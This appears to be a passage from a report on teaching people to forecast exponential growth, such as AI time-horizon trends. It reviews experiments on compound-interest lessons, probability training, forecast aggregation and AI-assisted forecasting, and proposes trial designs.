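Financial education offers a stricter test, because researchers can check whether people use what they have learned when money is at stake. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, made a video lesson on compound interest from a popular investment guide. Much of it was about the rule of 72, a shortcut for doubling times:

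doubling time ≈ 72 / (growth per period in per cent)

At 8% a year, money doubles in about nine years. The rule for estimating doubling time works well at the rates savers usually see, but not at the yearly growth rates in AI charts.

| Growth | Doubling time by the rule of 72 | Exact doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | 9.0 years | 9.0 years |
| 19% a month | 3.8 months | 4.0 months |
| 230% a year | 3.8 months | 7.0 months |
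| 900% a year (tenfold) | 1.0 month | 3.6 months |

The rule of 72 estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. An official who hears that time horizons grow by 230% a year and applies the rule will expect them to grow about 84-fold in two years, but the correct figure is 11-fold. Anyone who teaches the rule to readers of AI charts should tell them to use it only with monthly rates.

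Ambuehl and colleagues ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk. The first, in 2014, had 504 participants. Some watched the video, and a control group watched one about index funds. For the second, in 2018, with 401 participants, the researchers split the video into three parts and added six practice questions. Anyone who forgot to compound got an automatic message explaining the mistake.

Participants then said how much money today they would accept in place of various future payments. Each payment was described twice, for example as $20 in 36 days and as the proceeds of $10 invested at 2% a day for 36 days. These are worth almost the same, so a person who understands compounding should value them equally, however impatient they are. The gap between the two valuations measures how badly someone has misjudged the growth.

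| Measure | Video only: control | Video only: taught | Video and practice: control | Video and practice: taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a test | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Value today of $1 in future proceeds | 59 cents | 73 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |
| Average gap between the two valuations, per dollar | 24.4 cents | 22.9 cents | 25.7 cents | 18.6 cents |

The two lessons, one with practice and one with only a video, worked equally well when judged by test scores or by whether people put a higher value on compound growth. But only the lesson with practice clearly reduced people's errors, by about 28%. The small improvement after the video alone could easily be due to chance.

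This is because roughly 60% of people had undervalued compound growth at the start, while the rest had judged it correctly or overvalued it. The video alone raised valuations in both groups, which made the first group more accurate and the second less accurate. With practice and feedback, valuations rose only among people who would otherwise have been too low.

Ambuehl and colleagues also tested parts of the 2014 video separately. People who saw only the explanation and the rule of 72 scored 65% on the test but hardly changed their valuations. Others saw a short explanation with anecdotes about small sums that grew into fortunes, and heard that Einstein had supposedly called compound interest the most powerful force in the universe. They scored only 49%, yet they valued a future dollar at 78 cents, more than people who had watched the whole video. This narrowed their average gap to 19.8 cents,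 but apparently by luck, since most people's valuations had been too low to begin with.

A speaker who tells officials that exponential growth is astonishing may likewise raise their forecasts, whether or not those were too low, without teaching them how to work one out.

The two experiments took place four years apart with different people, so the evidence for practice comes from comparing each lesson with its own control group rather than comparing the lessons directly. The difference is still large. Participants could also use calculators, the internet or advice, but only about a quarter in 2014 and fewer than 8% in 2018 said they had used any of these during the test, even though correct answers could earn them money. Giving officials a doubling-time calculator may therefore achieve little unless using it becomes part of their job.

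Researchers took all these measurements within about an hour of the lesson. To find out which effects last, they would have to measure the same people again later. In *Evaluating the Effects of a Low-Cost, Online Financial Education Program*, Clark, Lin and colleagues (2024) twice surveyed older people who had read short stories about compound interest, inflation and spreading risk, with eight months between surveys. A trial with growth charts could use the same schedule.

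### An hour of probability training

Besides understanding compounding, forecasters have to judge how likely a trend is to continue. The best-known trial of forecasting training is the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a tournament run by the US intelligence community from 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers and colleagues describe randomly assigning volunteers to training or no training, and to working alone or in teams. The training taught people to start from similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters into elite teams all improved accuracy.

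In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) followed the training over four years. The training took less than an hour. It improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the control condition, and practice also helped.

Such a gain would still have left superforecasters far off in their forecast of AI performance on MATH. They gave a 9.3% probability to the score that models reached, which earns a Brier score of 0.82. An 11% improvement would bring that to 0.73, equivalent to a forecast of about 14%.

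The superforecasters' results are a rough test of whether forecasting training transfers to AI. Many of them had earned the title in the Good Judgment Project, and in 2022 they did worse on AI questions than people who knew the field. So a good record on elections and conflicts doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks. The training may still have helped, since nobody knows how they would have done without it.

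The training will probably carry over only in part to forecasts of AI capability. Most of the tournament's questions closed within months, so forecasters soon found out how they had done, but someone forecasting a time horizon for 2030 waits years for feedback. The advice to look for similar past cases is also harder to follow, because it is unclear whether to compare METR's trend with solar power, which kept growing, or with aircraft speeds, which levelled off. The training is more likely to help with questions such as the best benchmark score by December, where past benchmarks provide plenty of comparisons.

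The project's methods for combining forecasts carry a particular risk. Its statisticians found that an average of many forecasts is often too cautious, because each person knows only part of the story. They therefore moved it towards 0 or 1, for example with

p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the average forecast and a is greater than 1. With a at 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This works when people hold different pieces of information that point the same way. When they have all missed the same news, it makes things worse. Applied to the superforecasters' 9.3%, the formula gives 1%.

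### Aids for questions about AI

A statistical baseline is the easiest aid to provide for AI questions. AI Digest gave everyone in its survey a starting value for each quantity they had to forecast. Without a comparison group, the survey can't show whether these values helped. A baseline also has to be current, and the survey's revenue figure was out of date.

An expert panel such as LEAP could test whether forecasts improve when forecasters see the doubling time their answers imply. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was three hours, while its median date for reaching eight hours was 2037. Together, these medians imply a doubling time of more than seven years. The institute could show a random half of its respondents their own implied doubling times, let them revise their answers, and score the revised year-end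 forecasts within months.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg and colleagues, reports a trial of structured disagreement among 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither side moved much towards the other, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The study measured agreement about a distant risk, not the accuracy of forecasts of AI capability growth. Sceptics and enthusiasts might get further with METR's chart, where they would only have to agree on what time horizon would surprise them next year.

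Help from AI looks more promising, though the main trial was not about AI progress. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and access to a language model. Some had an assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice, while others had one designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than people with a weaker model that offered no predictions.

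Surprisingly, the bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. People may have ignored its worst advice and used the rest, or talking a question through may help in itself. With only six questions, one unusual question can also change the result a lot, and leaving out one such question put the good adviser clearly ahead. On questions about AI, a language model that can't look up newer results may present last year's scores as current, because its training text ends at some date.

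Other ideas are still only recommendations. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues propose teaching graph reading as a separate skill from mathematics, with exercises in reading, interpreting, predicting and criticising. This sounds sensible, since even the computer scientists in their study needed the lesson, but the two slides they tested were much more limited than the teaching they propose.

### When a lesson raises every forecast

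In the coronavirus experiments, the researchers treated a higher forecast as a better one. The German students were given 50,000 US cases on 25 March 2020 and asked to forecast the number for 9 April. Five doublings give 1.6 million, but the United States had reported fewer than 500,000 cases by then because growth had slowed. A student who compounded correctly would therefore have forecast more than three times the reported number, while one who remembered the reported number and gave it as the forecast would have looked biased.

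The exercise was meant to teach what constant doubling implies, and it is still useful for that. But a reader who applied the lesson to METR's time horizons just before they levelled off would make the same mistake.

Even if a trend continues, an aid that raises all forecasts may leave people no more accurate on average. Suppose the right answer for a time horizon in two years is 64 hours, and one reader expects 14 hours while another expects 64. A lesson that raises both forecasts by 142%, as in the German experiment, takes them to 34 and 155 hours. The first forecast goes from 4.6 times too low to 1.9 times too low, and the second from exactly right to 2.4 times too high. Measured in ratios, the average error is unchanged.

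Ambuehl and colleagues measured this kind of overcorrection and found it among people who watched the video without practice. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that students using the logarithmic axis forecast too high even before the lesson. Their main analysis of the lesson covers only the tasks that each axis had made difficult, so it doesn't show whether the lesson made those high forecasts better or worse.

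Overconfidence is a separate danger, because a person can make a reasonable central forecast and still be far too sure that the trend will continue. Mellers and colleagues found that probability training improved calibration, but the questions were about world politics. None of the trials with growth curves collected a range as well as a number, so they can't show whether people who learn to compound also start to trust the curve too much.

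A single trial could measure whether people underestimate growth that continues and overestimate growth that flattens. Researchers would teach one group, but not another, to calculate compound growth, then show everyone a mixture of real historical series, some of which kept growing and some of which flattened soon afterwards. Participants would give a forecast and a 90% range for each. A good lesson would improve forecasts of the series that kept growing without worsening forecasts of those that flattened, and about nine in ten results would fall inside the ranges. A third group could also practise looking for what might limit growth.
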